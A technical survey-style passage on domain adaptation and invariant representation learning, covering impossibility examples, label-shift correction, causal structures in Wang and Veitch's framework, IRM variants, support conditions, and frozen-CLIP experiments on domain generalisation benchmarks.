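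*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which marginal invariance holds exactly, but a head with no source errors is wrong on every target input. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both domains. Now let φ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The features are then uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, but label 1 corresponds to features above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. At every feature value, a head is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1.

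The bound still holds here, but λ* has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound is no longer useful. Both labels are equally common in both domains, so a change in label frequencies did not cause the rise.

A φ that maps each target input x to 2 − x would have worked. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, and label 1 now lies above 1/2 in both domains. We cannot tell the good φ from the bad one using labelled source data and unlabelled target data, since both maps match the features perfectly and allow zero source error. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give another example of two representations that tie on the training objective but differ radically in target risk. They use it to show that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the domains or some other assumption.

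Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ* with the average gap between P_S(Y = 1 | φ(X)) and P_T(Y = 1 | φ(X)). The gap is zero under sufficiency, so matched features and sufficiency would together be enough. Both can hold only when the label frequencies agree.

When they disagree, perfect matching does direct damage. Any head on matched features must predict disease equally often in both clinics. If it is perfect where half the patients are ill, it also calls half the patients ill where only 10% are, and its accuracy there is at most 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the mirror image, with frequencies of 50% and 90%, and put the ceiling at 20%, which appears to be a slip.) In general the two error rates sum to at least the difference in label frequency, here 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers imperfect matching. If the label distributions differ more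 than the feature distributions do, the errors sum to at least

½·(d_Y − d_φ)²

where d_Y and d_φ are the Jensen–Shannon distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the label distributions and between the feature distributions. The result is more general but looser, and gives only 0.07 for the two clinics.

They then trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images whose label frequencies differ. In four transfer tasks, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising, as we would expect from the theorem. We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the decline came from differences in label frequencies, because features can also line up with the wrong labels, as in the example with uniform inputs.

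### The accuracy cost of hiding the domain

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the lowest possible cost of marginal invariance for a binary label and two domains. They assume that the full input determines both the label and the domain, so a predictor with access to everything would have zero log loss. With features that are independent of the domain, the log loss over the combined data is at least

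Δ·H(E)

where Δ is the difference in label frequency between the domains and H(E) is the entropy of the domain, a measure of how uncertain we are about where a random example came from.

The best such φ for the two clinics sorts patients into three groups, each making up the same share of patients at both clinics, with some patients assigned at random to make the shares match. One group, with 10% of patients, is ill at both clinics. Another, with 50%, is healthy at both. All of the loss comes from the remaining 40%, who are ill at the first clinic and healthy at the second. Predicting their label amounts to guessing the clinic, and φ contains no information about the clinic. If the clinics contribute equal amounts of data, H(E) = ln 2 and the log loss is 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28. The loss is lower when one clinic is much larger, because the errors can then be concentrated on the smaller one.

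The same paper proves the converse, that a representation that keeps all the information about the label must also carry at least I(E; Y) of information about the domain, which is the amount the label itself carries. For example, if disease is more common at one clinic, a perfect diagnosis partly reveals which clinic the patient came from. A method that penalizes all information about the domain will therefore make the diagnosis less accurate.

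### Two impossibility examples from 2026

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the source and target inputs never overlap. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, obtain a similar failure when every possible input occurs in both. Maximal coding rate reduction is a training objective that favours features that spread out overall but stay within a few directions for each class. Their model resembles the two-feature example, except that c always equals y, and s differs from y with probability δ. An encoder that uses only s can map its two values to two perpendicular vectors. The encoder's score on the objective depends on δ only through δ(1 − δ), so the score is the same at δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, as is the distribution of the features. A head fitted at δ = 0.01 is wrong 1% of the time at that value and 99% of the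 time at δ = 0.99.

They then add a requirement, modelled on IRM, that one linear map of the features maximises the coding score in every training domain. The encoder based on s meets this exactly, whatever the values of δ, and would still meet it after the reversal, because the score measures how well the classes are separated but not which class lies in which direction, and the reversal only swaps the classes' directions. IRM's own condition under log loss would exclude s given two training domains with different values of δ, because the best head on s changes with δ.

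As long as s is sometimes wrong in training, using c gives an encoder a strictly higher score, and any encoder that maximises the objective is safe in this model. The failure affects only encoders that come arbitrarily close to the maximum without reaching it. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with this objective on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training photographs of each type of bird show its usual background, land or water. On test images with the opposite background, accuracy was 46.8% overall and 10.9% for waterbirds on land. The objective therefore did not prevent reliance on the background, although pooled training might have led to the same reliance.

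In the other example, features are stable in only some of the domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* describes four domains with equally common labels. In the first two, x₁ equals y and x₂ is noise. In the other two, x₂ equals y and x₁ is noise. A representation with label-conditional invariance across all four cannot keep either feature intact, because each equals y in one pair of domains and is noise in the other. The paper concludes that such a representation must suppress at least one useful factor, while separate representations for the two pairs could preserve both.

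The loss is smaller than this suggests. Let the noise be a fair ±1 coin flip and take φ = x₁ + x₂. Given y = +1, φ is 2 or 0 with equal probability in all four domains, so the condition holds. A head that follows the sign of φ and guesses when φ = 0 is right 75% of the time in every domain. φ discards only which feature is +1 and which is −1 when they disagree. A predictor that sees both features but not the domain cannot beat 75% on average over the four domains either, because each feature is right equally often when they disagree. Reaching 100% requires knowing which pair of domains the input came from. The paper's proposed model sends each input to specialised sub-networks, so it could gain here only if the input also contained a clue to that pair, such as the style of an image.

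The paper also proves that adding domains never increases the label information in the best representation that meets label-conditional invariance exactly. Its experiment on rotated and coloured digits increased the number of training domains with the total amount of data fixed. CORAL, a method that matches feature covariances across all domains, lost 2.6 percentage points from its peak accuracy at the lowest penalty weight and 7.9 at the highest. The proposed model lost 1.9. CORAL ignores labels when it matches features, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. Each domain had fewer examples as the number of domains grew, but the reduction was the same at every penalty weight, so the larger losses at high weights probably come from the matching.

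## How the causal structure decides whether the fitted head is optimal everywhere

Wang and Veitch propose choosing between these conditions according to what changes between domains and whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. The same facts determine whether a head fitted on the right features in training is still the best head in a new domain.

### Shifts driven by a hidden common cause

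Let Z be the hidden influences on the input X that a predictor should ignore, such as room lighting. Wang and Veitch call Z a spurious factor if it causes X and does not cause Y, but is still statistically associated with Y. Without this association, even ordinary training would not favor predictors that rely on Z.

A function g of the input is counterfactually invariant if changing Z, and nothing else, would never change its value:

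g(X(z)) = g(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Here X(z) is the input we would have seen if Z had been z. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the definition to make sense of a common test of language models, which involves replacing an irrelevant word in a review and checking whether the prediction changes. Let X_inv be the part of the input that Z does not affect. A function is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on the input only through X_inv. In a retinal photograph, X_inv includes a damaged blood vessel but not the overall brightness.

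Wang and Veitch then describe how domains may differ. A hidden variable U is a common cause of Z and Y, and only the distribution of U changes:

Pₑ(X, Y) = Σ P₀(X, Y, Z = z | U = u)·Pₑ(U = u), summed over all z and u

P₀ is the same in every domain. Two further requirements are that no other variable in the system causes U and that U does not confound the relationship between X_inv and Y, meaning that it does not influence both by separate routes.

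### The three possible structures

Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure meet this description. The proof goes through the possible arrows.

1. Suppose Y causes X_inv. U has to cause Y directly, since otherwise it would not be a common cause of Z and Y. It cannot also cause X_inv, because it would then confound X_inv and Y. This is the anti-causal structure.
2. Suppose X_inv causes Y, and U causes Y directly. Again U cannot also cause X_inv. This is the confounded-outcome structure.
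3. Suppose X_inv causes Y, and U reaches Y only through X_inv. This is the confounded-descendant structure.

| Structure | Main arrows | Wang and Veitch's example | Same in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | U → Y → X_inv | Retinal photographs, where disease damages the vessels | X_inv given Y |
| Confounded outcome | U → Y ← X_inv | Whether readers will find a product review helpful | X_inv |
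| Confounded descendant | U → X_inv → Y | Disease predicted from many medical tests, with patient demographics as Z | Y given X_inv |

The last column follows from the arrows, because the domain affects the other variables only through U. In the confounded-descendant structure, for example, the domain affects Y only through X_inv, so it provides no further information about Y once X_inv is known.

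### Confounded descendant: the head is optimal everywhere

Take φ(X) = X_inv and suppose it has finitely many values v. The risk of a head w is

Rₑ(w∘φ) = Σ_v Pₑ(v)·[Σ_y P(y | v)·ℓ(w(v), y)]

The domain affects only the weights Pₑ(v). The expression in brackets is the same everywhere, so the output w(v) that minimises it in one domain minimises it in all. Pooled training finds that output for every v that occurs in the training data. The fitted head is therefore head-optimal everywhere, provided that new domains contain no new values of v.

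Wang and Veitch also state that in this structure every counterfactually invariant φ satisfies sufficiency, meaning that P(Y | φ(X)) is the same in all domains. This is true if φ keeps all the information about the label that X_inv contains, but not in general. For example, a constant φ is counterfactually invariant, but the label frequency can change with U, and the best constant prediction changes with it. A first stage that drops one of the label's causes can lose the guarantee as well as some accuracy, because the best head on the remaining causes may depend on how common the missing cause is.

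*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a parallel result. In its model, core factors X^c generate the label, and core and non-core factors together generate the image. If a predictor depends only on X^c and has the lowest possible loss in the training domain, it also has the lowest possible loss in any domain whose values of X^c all occurred in training. Zhang and colleagues obtain a Bayes predictor, which Wang and Veitch do not, because they assume the rest of the image carries no further information about the label once X^c is known. Wang and Veitch allow the label to have its own effects on other parts of the input. These effects could improve prediction in any single domain, but a head on X_inv cannot use them.

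### Confounded outcome: no guarantee without further structure

Here U acts on the label directly and may change what the features mean. Suppose that for cameras, detailed reviews are helpful 80% of the time and reviews without detail are unhelpful 80% of the time. For novels, where detail gives away the plot, suppose both rates are 20%. Half the reviews of each product are detailed. A representation that records only whether a review is detailed is counterfactually invariant to the writer's mood, and its distribution is the same for both products. Yet the best head for cameras is wrong about 80% of novel reviews. Both products have the same label frequencies, so a difference in those frequencies can't explain the errors.

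Wang and Veitch conclude that nothing follows in this case without more structure, and they refer to an assumption from Veitch and colleagues that would be enough. Suppose the effects of X_inv and U add up:

Y = g(X_inv) + h(U) + noise

where the noise averages zero at every value of X_inv. X_inv and U are independent in this structure, so the best prediction under squared loss is

Eₑ[Y | X_inv = v] = g(v) + Eₑ[h(U)]

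Only the last term can vary between domains, and it is a single number. Veitch and colleagues also require P(Y) to stay the same. The average of Y is then fixed, and so is the average of g(X_inv), so Eₑ[h(U)] cannot change and the head is optimal everywhere. If the average label rose by δ, the old head would be too low by δ on every input, which would add δ² to the mean squared error. A developer who knew the new average could correct this by adding δ to the predictions. The camera example violates the additivity assumption because the product type reverses the effect of detail instead of adding to it.

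### Anti-causal: only the label frequencies can spoil the head

When the label causes the features, P(φ(X) | Y) is the same in every domain for any counterfactually invariant φ. The average loss of a head on examples with a given label is therefore the same too, and the new domain can only change how often each label comes up. For any head w,

R_new(w∘φ) = Σ_y P_new(y)·E[ℓ(w(φ(X)), y) | Y = y]

Multiplying and dividing by P_train(y), the label frequency in the pooled training data, gives

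R_new(w∘φ) = E_train[(P_new(Y)/P_train(Y))·ℓ(w(φ(X)), Y)]

as long as every label in the new domain also occurs in training. The new risk is the training risk with each example reweighted by how much more or less common its label has become.

Wang and Veitch infer that the fitted head will be nearly optimal if the frequencies change little. We can put a number on "nearly". Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of the ratio P_new(y)/P_train(y), and let v be the best head for the new domain. For a loss that is never negative, the fitted head ŵ satisfies

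R_new(ŵ∘φ) ≤ M·R_train(ŵ∘φ) ≤ M·R_train(v∘φ) ≤ (M/m)·R_new(v∘φ)

The middle step holds because ŵ is the best head in training. With two labels, M/m is the factor by which the odds of the label have changed. Wang and Veitch think limited changes of this kind are common in practice, but the chest X-rays described earlier are an exception. The factor between the two training hospital systems is about 43, which makes the bound almost useless.

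The two-feature example shows how a head can keep its accuracy in a new domain but no longer be the best predictor there. Suppose c equals y with probability 0.8 in both domains, and P(y = +1) rises from 0.5 in training to 0.9 in the new domain. The head fitted in training is wrong on 20% of examples with either label, so its accuracy is still 0.8. But a predictor that ignores the input and always answers +1 now has accuracy 0.9.

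### Correcting the head

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are the sum of a term for the evidence and a term for the label frequency. The evidence term depends only on P(φ(X) | Y) and carries over to the new domain. The frequency term was ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and is now ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9. The best head in the new domain therefore has log-odds of

c·ln 4 + ln 9

which is a probability of 36/37 for +1 when c = +1 and 9/13 when c = −1.

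| Predictor in the new domain | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old head on c | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability 0.9 for +1, whatever the input | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Old head with ln 9 added | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The corrected head always predicts +1, so it is no more accurate than a predictor that ignores the input, but its probabilities are much better. These probabilities would help a clinic that refers patients whose risk is above some threshold.

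With more than two labels, the correction multiplies each label's probability by P_new(y)/P_train(y) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It does not change φ, so it suits a frozen representation. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) derives the same correction for a Bayesian head on a frozen network. For a numerical label with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the correction adds βσ² to every prediction if the ratio of new to training label densities is proportional to exp(βy).

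All of this requires P_new(Y), which a developer can estimate from the features without labels from the new domain. In the example, c is +1 in a fraction 0.2 + 0.6p of cases, where p is the frequency of y = +1. If c is +1 in 74% of the new inputs, p must be 0.9. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) develop methods for this kind of problem, and both assume that P(X | Y) has not changed. An invariant φ makes that assumption much safer. If we did the same calculation with the unstable feature s, which matched y 90% of the time in training but matches it 10% of the time in deployment, we would estimate p as 0.1 instead of 0.9.

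The estimate also depends on the quality of the head's probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibration first. If the head's probabilities implied that c was 95% reliable, the estimate of p would be about 0.77. The procedure also needs inputs from the new domain, so it is a form of domain adaptation. Without them, a developer has to guess the frequency or keep the old head.

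### Matching the first stage to the structure

These results assume that φ already ignores Z. Wang and Veitch also ask which first-stage methods can achieve this when nobody has recorded Z.

Their result on complete and strictly enforced augmentation holds in all three structures. Merely adding the copies to the training data also requires that Z be purely spurious, meaning that once X_inv and Z are known, the rest of the input carries no information about Y. A predictor trained on the copies then gains nothing by using the other features. Even with perfect augmentation, the head fitted on X_inv in the second stage can still fail if the label frequencies change or if U changes the meaning of the features.

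Counterfactual invariance implies a different condition on distributions in each causal structure: label-conditional invariance in the anti-causal structure, marginal invariance in the confounded-outcome structure, and sufficiency in the confounded-descendant structure (with the proviso about keeping label information). A developer who enforces the condition that matches their structure therefore doesn't exclude the representation they want, but enforcing a different one may exclude it and push φ towards Z.

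None of these implications holds in reverse. In the two-feature example, even the unstable feature s satisfies marginal invariance. Veitch and colleagues explain that such conditions concern whole distributions, while counterfactual invariance concerns each individual input, and that observational data cannot establish counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) describes conditional independence as one of the only testable implications of counterfactual invariance.

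IRM relaxes sufficiency, so it suits the confounded-descendant structure. In the anti-causal structure there is usually no representation that meets its requirement, and even a constant fails when label frequencies differ. Wang and Veitch repair this by choosing reference frequencies P₀(Y) and requiring one head to minimise

Eₑ[(P₀(Y)/Pₑ(Y))·ℓ(w(φ(X)), Y)]

in every training domain. The weights give all the domains the same label frequencies. If P(φ(X) | Y) is also the same, the expression is the same function of w in every domain and so has the same minimiser. Every representation with label-conditional invariance therefore passes.

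The best direct evidence that the invariance condition should match the causal structure comes from Veitch and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model BERT on text with a recorded nuisance. They penalised differences in predictions between values of the nuisance, either overall or separately for each label. In one anti-causal test, they predicted review scores after altering the words "the" and "a" to carry the nuisance. Changing the nuisance flipped 1.4% of predictions under the best label-by-label penalty and 2.8% under the best overall penalty. On unaltered product reviews, the overall penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive to changes in sentiment words. The overall penalty did help when the label was readers' votes, which came after the text. These penalties compare values of a known nuisance, whereas Wang and Veitch's conditions compare domains, so the experiments support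 the general principle more than any particular domain-based method.

### How a change in label frequency breaks IRM

Wang and Veitch test their account on simulated data with a stable feature X₁ and an unstable feature X₂, each +1 or −1. X₁ equals Y with probability 0.75 in every domain. X₂ equals Y with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95 in four training domains and 0.1 in the test domain.

In the anti-causal version, they draw Y first and then both features. In the four training domains, Y is −1 in 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% of examples, and in the test domain it is −1 in half of them. In the confounded-descendant version, they draw X₁ with the same frequencies, then Y from X₁, then X₂ from Y. The table gives the log-odds that each method assigned to Y = +1. The best head on X₁ alone would give 1.10 when X₁ = +1 and −1.10 when X₁ = −1.

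| Data | Method | X₁ = +1, X₂ = +1 | X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | X₁ = −1, X₂ = +1 | X₁ = −1, X₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | IRM | 2.53 | −0.93 | −0.08 | −3.19 |
| Anti-causal | Reweighted IRM | 1.16 | 1.08 | −1.11 | −1.03 |
| Confounded descendant | IRM | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Confounded descendant | Reweighted IRM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the anti-causal data, plain IRM predicts +1 only when both features are +1, and gets 42.5% accuracy in the test domain. Reweighted IRM almost ignores X₂ and reaches the optimum of 75%. On the other data, reweighting fails because balancing the labels changes how often X₁ equals Y, from 75% in every domain to about 61% in two of them and 72% in the other two. No informative feature is then stable, so the method predicts 50% for everything.

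The experiment is tiny, and Wang and Veitch avoided settings in which the IRM penalty is known to fail for other reasons. But it isolates the effect of the causal structure well, since the methods and most of the numbers are the same in both halves. Developers using IRM often balance the labels as a routine step, frequently without reporting it, and the experiment shows that this is a causal assumption. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) similarly find, in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, that balancing in many cases does not selectively remove the unwanted dependence, and that it can interfere with other remedies such as regularisation.

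### Breaking the link between nuisance and label first

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, take another route to a predictor that is the best of its kind in every domain. They need only one training domain, but someone must have recorded the nuisance Z. Their domains have the form

Pₑ(Y, Z, X) = P(Y)·Pₑ(Z | Y)·P(X | Y, Z)

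so only the link between nuisance and label changes. The first step is to break that link. They reweight the training examples as Makar and colleagues do, or generate new ones, to imitate a domain P° in which the nuisance and label are independent.

Breaking the link between y and z is not always enough. In one example from Puli and colleagues, the input contains two quantities, y − z plus noise and y + z plus noise. Neither quantity alone predicts the label in the same way once the link changes, but a predictor fitted under P° would still use each separately. Their sum depends only on y and noise. Puli and colleagues therefore admit only representations φ for which, under P°, Z adds no information about the label once φ(X) is known.

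For such a φ, we can compute the predictor P°(Y | φ(X)) at any value of z from P(Y) and P(φ(X) | Y, Z), which are the same in every domain. Puli and colleagues prove that this predictor never does worse than ignoring the input. Suppose there is an admissible φ* such that, given φ*(X) and Z, no other admissible φ adds information about the label. Then for every combination of label and nuisance, φ* separates the labels at least as well as any other admissible φ. A new domain only changes how common these combinations are, so φ* is at least as good as the others in every domain. A developer can find φ* by searching for the admissible representation with the most information about the label under P°.

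The theorem covers only the head trained on the reweighted data, so the two-stage pipeline can fail even when the representation is admissible. In the two-feature example, the whole input (c, s) is admissible because it already contains s, so learning s adds nothing. A head fitted under P° gives s no weight. But if a developer froze this representation and fitted the head on the original data, as in step 4 of the pipeline, the head would rely on s again and score 0.1 in deployment.

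Puli and colleagues' actual algorithm is safer because it requires the pair (Y, φ(X)) to be independent of Z under P°. This makes P(φ(X) | Y) the same in every domain, so when P(Y) is also fixed, an ordinary head is optimal everywhere. The guarantee therefore comes from the anti-causal case with no label shift, an assumption Puli and colleagues relax only when the new label frequencies are known.

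They also argue that counterfactual invariance can discard too much information. For example, a head that can detect blur in a scan can give less weight to the vessel features, even if blur alone doesn't help predict disease, but a counterfactually invariant representation could not contain the blur.

In their tests, the link between nuisance and label was the reverse of the one in training, and both labels were equally common. On photographs of birds, with the border of each image as the recorded nuisance, accuracy was 66% with ordinary training, 83% with reweighting, and 90% for a model trained on data without the link. On chest X-rays from two sources, reweighting raised accuracy from 37% to 61%, still only 11 points better than guessing. The border of an X-ray probably captures only some of what distinguishes one scanner or department from another.

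### Whether the premises hold

The requirement that nothing else causes U excludes some ordinary ways of collecting data. Veitch and colleagues distinguish a common cause from selection, in which the label and the nuisance both affect whether an example enters the dataset. Their example is a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many, genre will predict the rating. A clinic that sees only referred patients could have the same problem. When the features cause the label and the association between label and nuisance is purely spurious, predictions should be independent of the nuisance if the association comes from a common cause, but independent of the nuisance given the label if it comes from selection.

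The requirement that X_inv and Y be unconfounded may be harder to meet. Age, for example, could affect both a patient's risk of retinopathy and how the vessels look. Clinics can also differ in their mix of severe and mild cases. If a reading of the vessels detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, it detects 75% of cases at a clinic where half are severe and 66% at one where a fifth are. P(φ(X) | Y) then differs between the clinics even though lighting doesn't affect φ, and adjusting for the frequency of disease won't correct this. Kaur and colleagues consider a related problem, in which the domain is correlated with the causes of the label, for instance because more women attend one hospital. They show that only the independence conditions that compare examples within a domain remain valid.

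Developers also have to know which causal structure their data has. Sometimes the way people produced the data settles this. Veitch and colleagues treat one collection of sentence pairs as anti-causal because annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. In the retinal case, the structure depends on what Y records. If Y is the patient's true condition, the structure is anti-causal, because disease damages the vessels. If Y is the grade a specialist gave to the same photograph, the photograph is a cause of Y. Poor lighting might then change the grade, in which case it would not count as spurious by Wang and Veitch's definition.

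The training data may not show which causal structure holds. Wang and Veitch point out that in the original version of their simulation, where the labels are equally common, drawing X₁ from Y gives exactly the same distribution as drawing Y from X₁. The two structures differ only in what would happen if the frequencies changed. Kaur and colleagues give tests that can distinguish selection, a common cause and a direct effect of the label, but these require a record of every relevant attribute, a single type of link between those attributes and the label, and no correlation between the domain and the label's causes. They conclude that, in general, determining the type of link requires outside knowledge.

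In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to learn the structure and the representation together. Their method measures how badly φ violates each of the three matching conditions, and penalises mainly the condition that φ violates least. They reason that a predictive representation can satisfy the right condition but not the wrong ones. They assume that P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all differ across the training domains. The method picked the right structure in at least 95% of runs on simulated data with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data built from published causal networks.

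The results on images are less convincing. The method labelled Colored-MNIST anti-causal in 92% of runs, but the digit satisfies all three conditions there if label frequencies are equal, so choosing between them means little. Its accuracy after the colours reversed was 45.2%, better than the 27.2% of ordinary training but worse than guessing. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Behnam and Wang trained on three of the four styles at a time. The method chose the anti-causal structure for two of the combinations and the confounded-descendant structure for the other two. Wang and Veitch's theory requires one structure for all domains, so these choices cannot all be right. For every combination, Behnam and Wang's own test also rejected all three conditions as exact descriptions, and they interpret each choice as the closest available structure.

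## What the training data must cover for the head to transfer

Training data constrain a head only at the feature values they contain. The fitted head in the confounded-descendant structure is therefore optimal in every domain only if new domains contain no new feature values. Ruan and colleagues state this requirement as an exact condition on the support of φ(X), the set of feature values that occur in a domain with positive probability.

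### When every source-optimal head transfers

With s for the source domain and t for the target, the worst-case score by which Ruan and colleagues judge a representation is its idealised risk:

R_ideal(φ) = E[ max R_t(w∘φ) over all heads w that minimise R_s(w∘φ) ], averaged over s and t

Ruan and colleagues study an idealised setting in which the heads minimise the true source risk, so there is no sampling error. A head can be any function of the features. They also assume that all variables are discrete and that every pair of domains has positive probability.

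Their main assumptions concern the domains:

- One Bayes predictor f* is valid in all of them. For every input x that occurs in a domain, f*(x) is the single best prediction there.
- Every domain has the same set of Bayes predictions. If f* outputs "dog" for some photograph, it also outputs "dog" for some sketch.

How strict this requirement is depends on the loss. For the error rate, only the most likely label of each input has to be the same across domains, and each label must be the most likely one for some input in every domain. For log loss, the whole distribution P(Y | x) has to be the same. The second assumption then fails if the highest probability of disease for any patient is 90% at one clinic and 95% at another.

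The theorem states that φ has the lowest possible idealised risk exactly when

1. φ loses no label information, meaning that some head on φ has the same average risk over the domains as f*;
2. φ(X) has the same support in every domain.

The lowest possible value is the Bayes risk of the full input, so every source-optimal head on such a φ is Bayes-optimal everywhere.

A representation that meets both conditions always exists. Let φ(x) = f*(x), which groups inputs by their Bayes prediction. A head can read f* directly off these features, so φ loses nothing, and the second assumption makes the supports equal. (Building this φ requires already knowing f*, so it proves that the conditions are compatible without helping anyone meet them.)

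To see that the conditions are sufficient:

1. If φ loses no label information, inputs with the same feature value z have the same Bayes prediction. Otherwise any output at z would be worse than f* for some of them.
2. That shared prediction is the only best output at z in every domain where z occurs.
3. A source-optimal head must therefore give it at every z in the source's support.
4. The target has the same support, so the head matches f* on every target input.

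They are also necessary:

1. Suppose the idealised risk of φ equals the Bayes risk. No head can beat the Bayes risk in any domain, and every pair of domains counts in the average, so every source-optimal head must reach the Bayes risk in every target.
2. Any one of these heads then reaches it on average, so φ loses no label information.
3. Suppose some z occurs in t but not in s. Take a source-optimal head and change its output at z. The new head is still source-optimal, but the two heads cannot both give the best output at z in t. One of them has a risk above the Bayes risk there, which contradicts step 1.

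The support condition is much weaker than marginal invariance because it does not depend on how often each value of φ occurs. Suppose a photograph fully determines the diagnosis in the two clinics where 50% and 10% of patients are ill. A φ that outputs the diagnosis then meets both of Ruan and colleagues' conditions, but under marginal invariance the error rates in the two clinics would sum to at least 0.4.

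The head can fail to transfer even when the supports match. In the earlier example with uniform inputs, the features match perfectly but no single head works for both domains, so φ loses label information in the sense of the theorem.

### A stronger premise than a stable feature

The two-feature example violates the first assumption because the relationship between s and y reverses in deployment. When c = +1 and s = −1, the probability that y = +1 is 17% in the first training domain and 97% in deployment. No single f* is valid in both, so the theorem doesn't apply to the full input. Ruan and colleagues reach a higher standard than the head on c, but only by assuming that the full input relates to the label in the same way in every domain.

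Under that assumption, φ also serves a different purpose, which is to connect inputs outside the training data to inputs in it. For example, φ can give a sketch of a dog the same features as a photograph of a dog. With unlimited data and a flexible predictor, pooled training would find f* at every input in the training data, so a nuisance could cause errors only on other inputs.

We can still apply the theorem to the example by treating c as the whole input. P(y | c) is the same in every domain and both values of c occur in each, so every source-optimal head on c is optimal among heads on c in every domain. Finding c is still left to the first stage.

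### No guarantee without knowledge of the target

A developer can't check from source data whether φ keeps the label information in a new domain. Ruan and colleagues prove that this matters. Suppose a developer chooses φ from the source alone, and φ beats a constant representation in some target domain of unseen inputs. Then there are infinitely many other valid target domains in which φ does worse than the constant. For the error rate, and a φ that involves no randomness, the argument is as follows:

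1. On a constant representation, the best head always predicts the most common source label, say "dog".
2. Since φ beats the constant somewhere, the head on φ must predict something else, say "cat", for some unseen input x.
3. Construct a domain in which x makes up a fraction 1 − δ of the examples and is always a dog, while the rest come from the source.
4. The constant has an error rate of at most δ there, and the head on φ has one of at least 1 − δ. If δ is below one half, φ does worse.

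The source data cannot rule out this domain, because x never occurs in them. A related result shows that if φ maps some unseen input to a feature value never found in the source, the worst source-optimal head has an error rate arbitrarily close to 100% in some domains.

These results count domains without weighting them by plausibility. A developer who knows how people assign labels can rule out a domain where pictures of cats are labelled "dog". Ruan and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain why domain generalisation methods had failed to beat pooled training on standard benchmarks. This explanation seems weak, since the theorem applies just as much to representations learned by pooled training. The theorem does establish that any guarantee must rest on target data or on an assumption about the target.

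### Experiments on PACS and with frozen CLIP

Ruan and colleagues tested the theory on the four image styles of PACS. They treated the dataset as the whole population and trained φ on labelled images. To imitate the worst source-optimal head, they added target images with random wrong labels to the head's training data, at a weight so small that the head still fitted the source almost perfectly. The average log-likelihood of the true target label was −0.8 when φ was trained on all four styles and −4.2 when the target style was excluded. A perfect score is 0, and guessing evenly among the seven classes would give −1.95.

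Ordinary heads lose much less accuracy than the worst case. In a more realistic version with held-out images and a support vector machine as the head, target accuracy was 96.7% when the first stage included every style and 82.6% when it excluded the target. Ruan and colleagues remark that such a classifier may be closer to the best source-optimal head than to the worst. The theorem's worst case is therefore a poor guide to what a typical user would get, though including the target style still clearly improved accuracy.

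Labels from every domain are rarely available, so Ruan and colleagues propose using captions instead. A photograph and a sketch of a dog have similar captions, so features that keep the information in captions should be similar for both images. CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, is trained in roughly this way, except that nothing in its training enforces matching supports. Ruan and colleagues froze CLIP, added a small network on top and trained that network with a "domain bottleneck", which penalizes information about the domain in the features. They then fitted a linear head on the source domains and tested it on a domain left out of both stages.

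The table gives average accuracy in percent on five benchmarks. VLCS combines collections of photographs. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet each mix several visual styles. TerraIncognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training of a whole network | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 41.3 | 53.0 |
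| Small CLIP, frozen | 81.1 | 90.3 | 70.6 | 47.7 | 29.6 |
| Small CLIP, added network, no bottleneck | 81.3 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 46.8 | 36.4 |
| Small CLIP, added network, bottleneck | 82.3 | 92.0 | 71.9 | 48.8 | 36.2 |
| Large CLIP, frozen | 80.7 | 93.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 | 36.9 |
| Large CLIP, added network, bottleneck | 81.6 | 94.9 | 80.0 | 53.7 | 40.6 |
| Large CLIP, added network and bottleneck trained on the target too | 86.8 | 97.2 | 86.3 | 66.7 | 76.5 |

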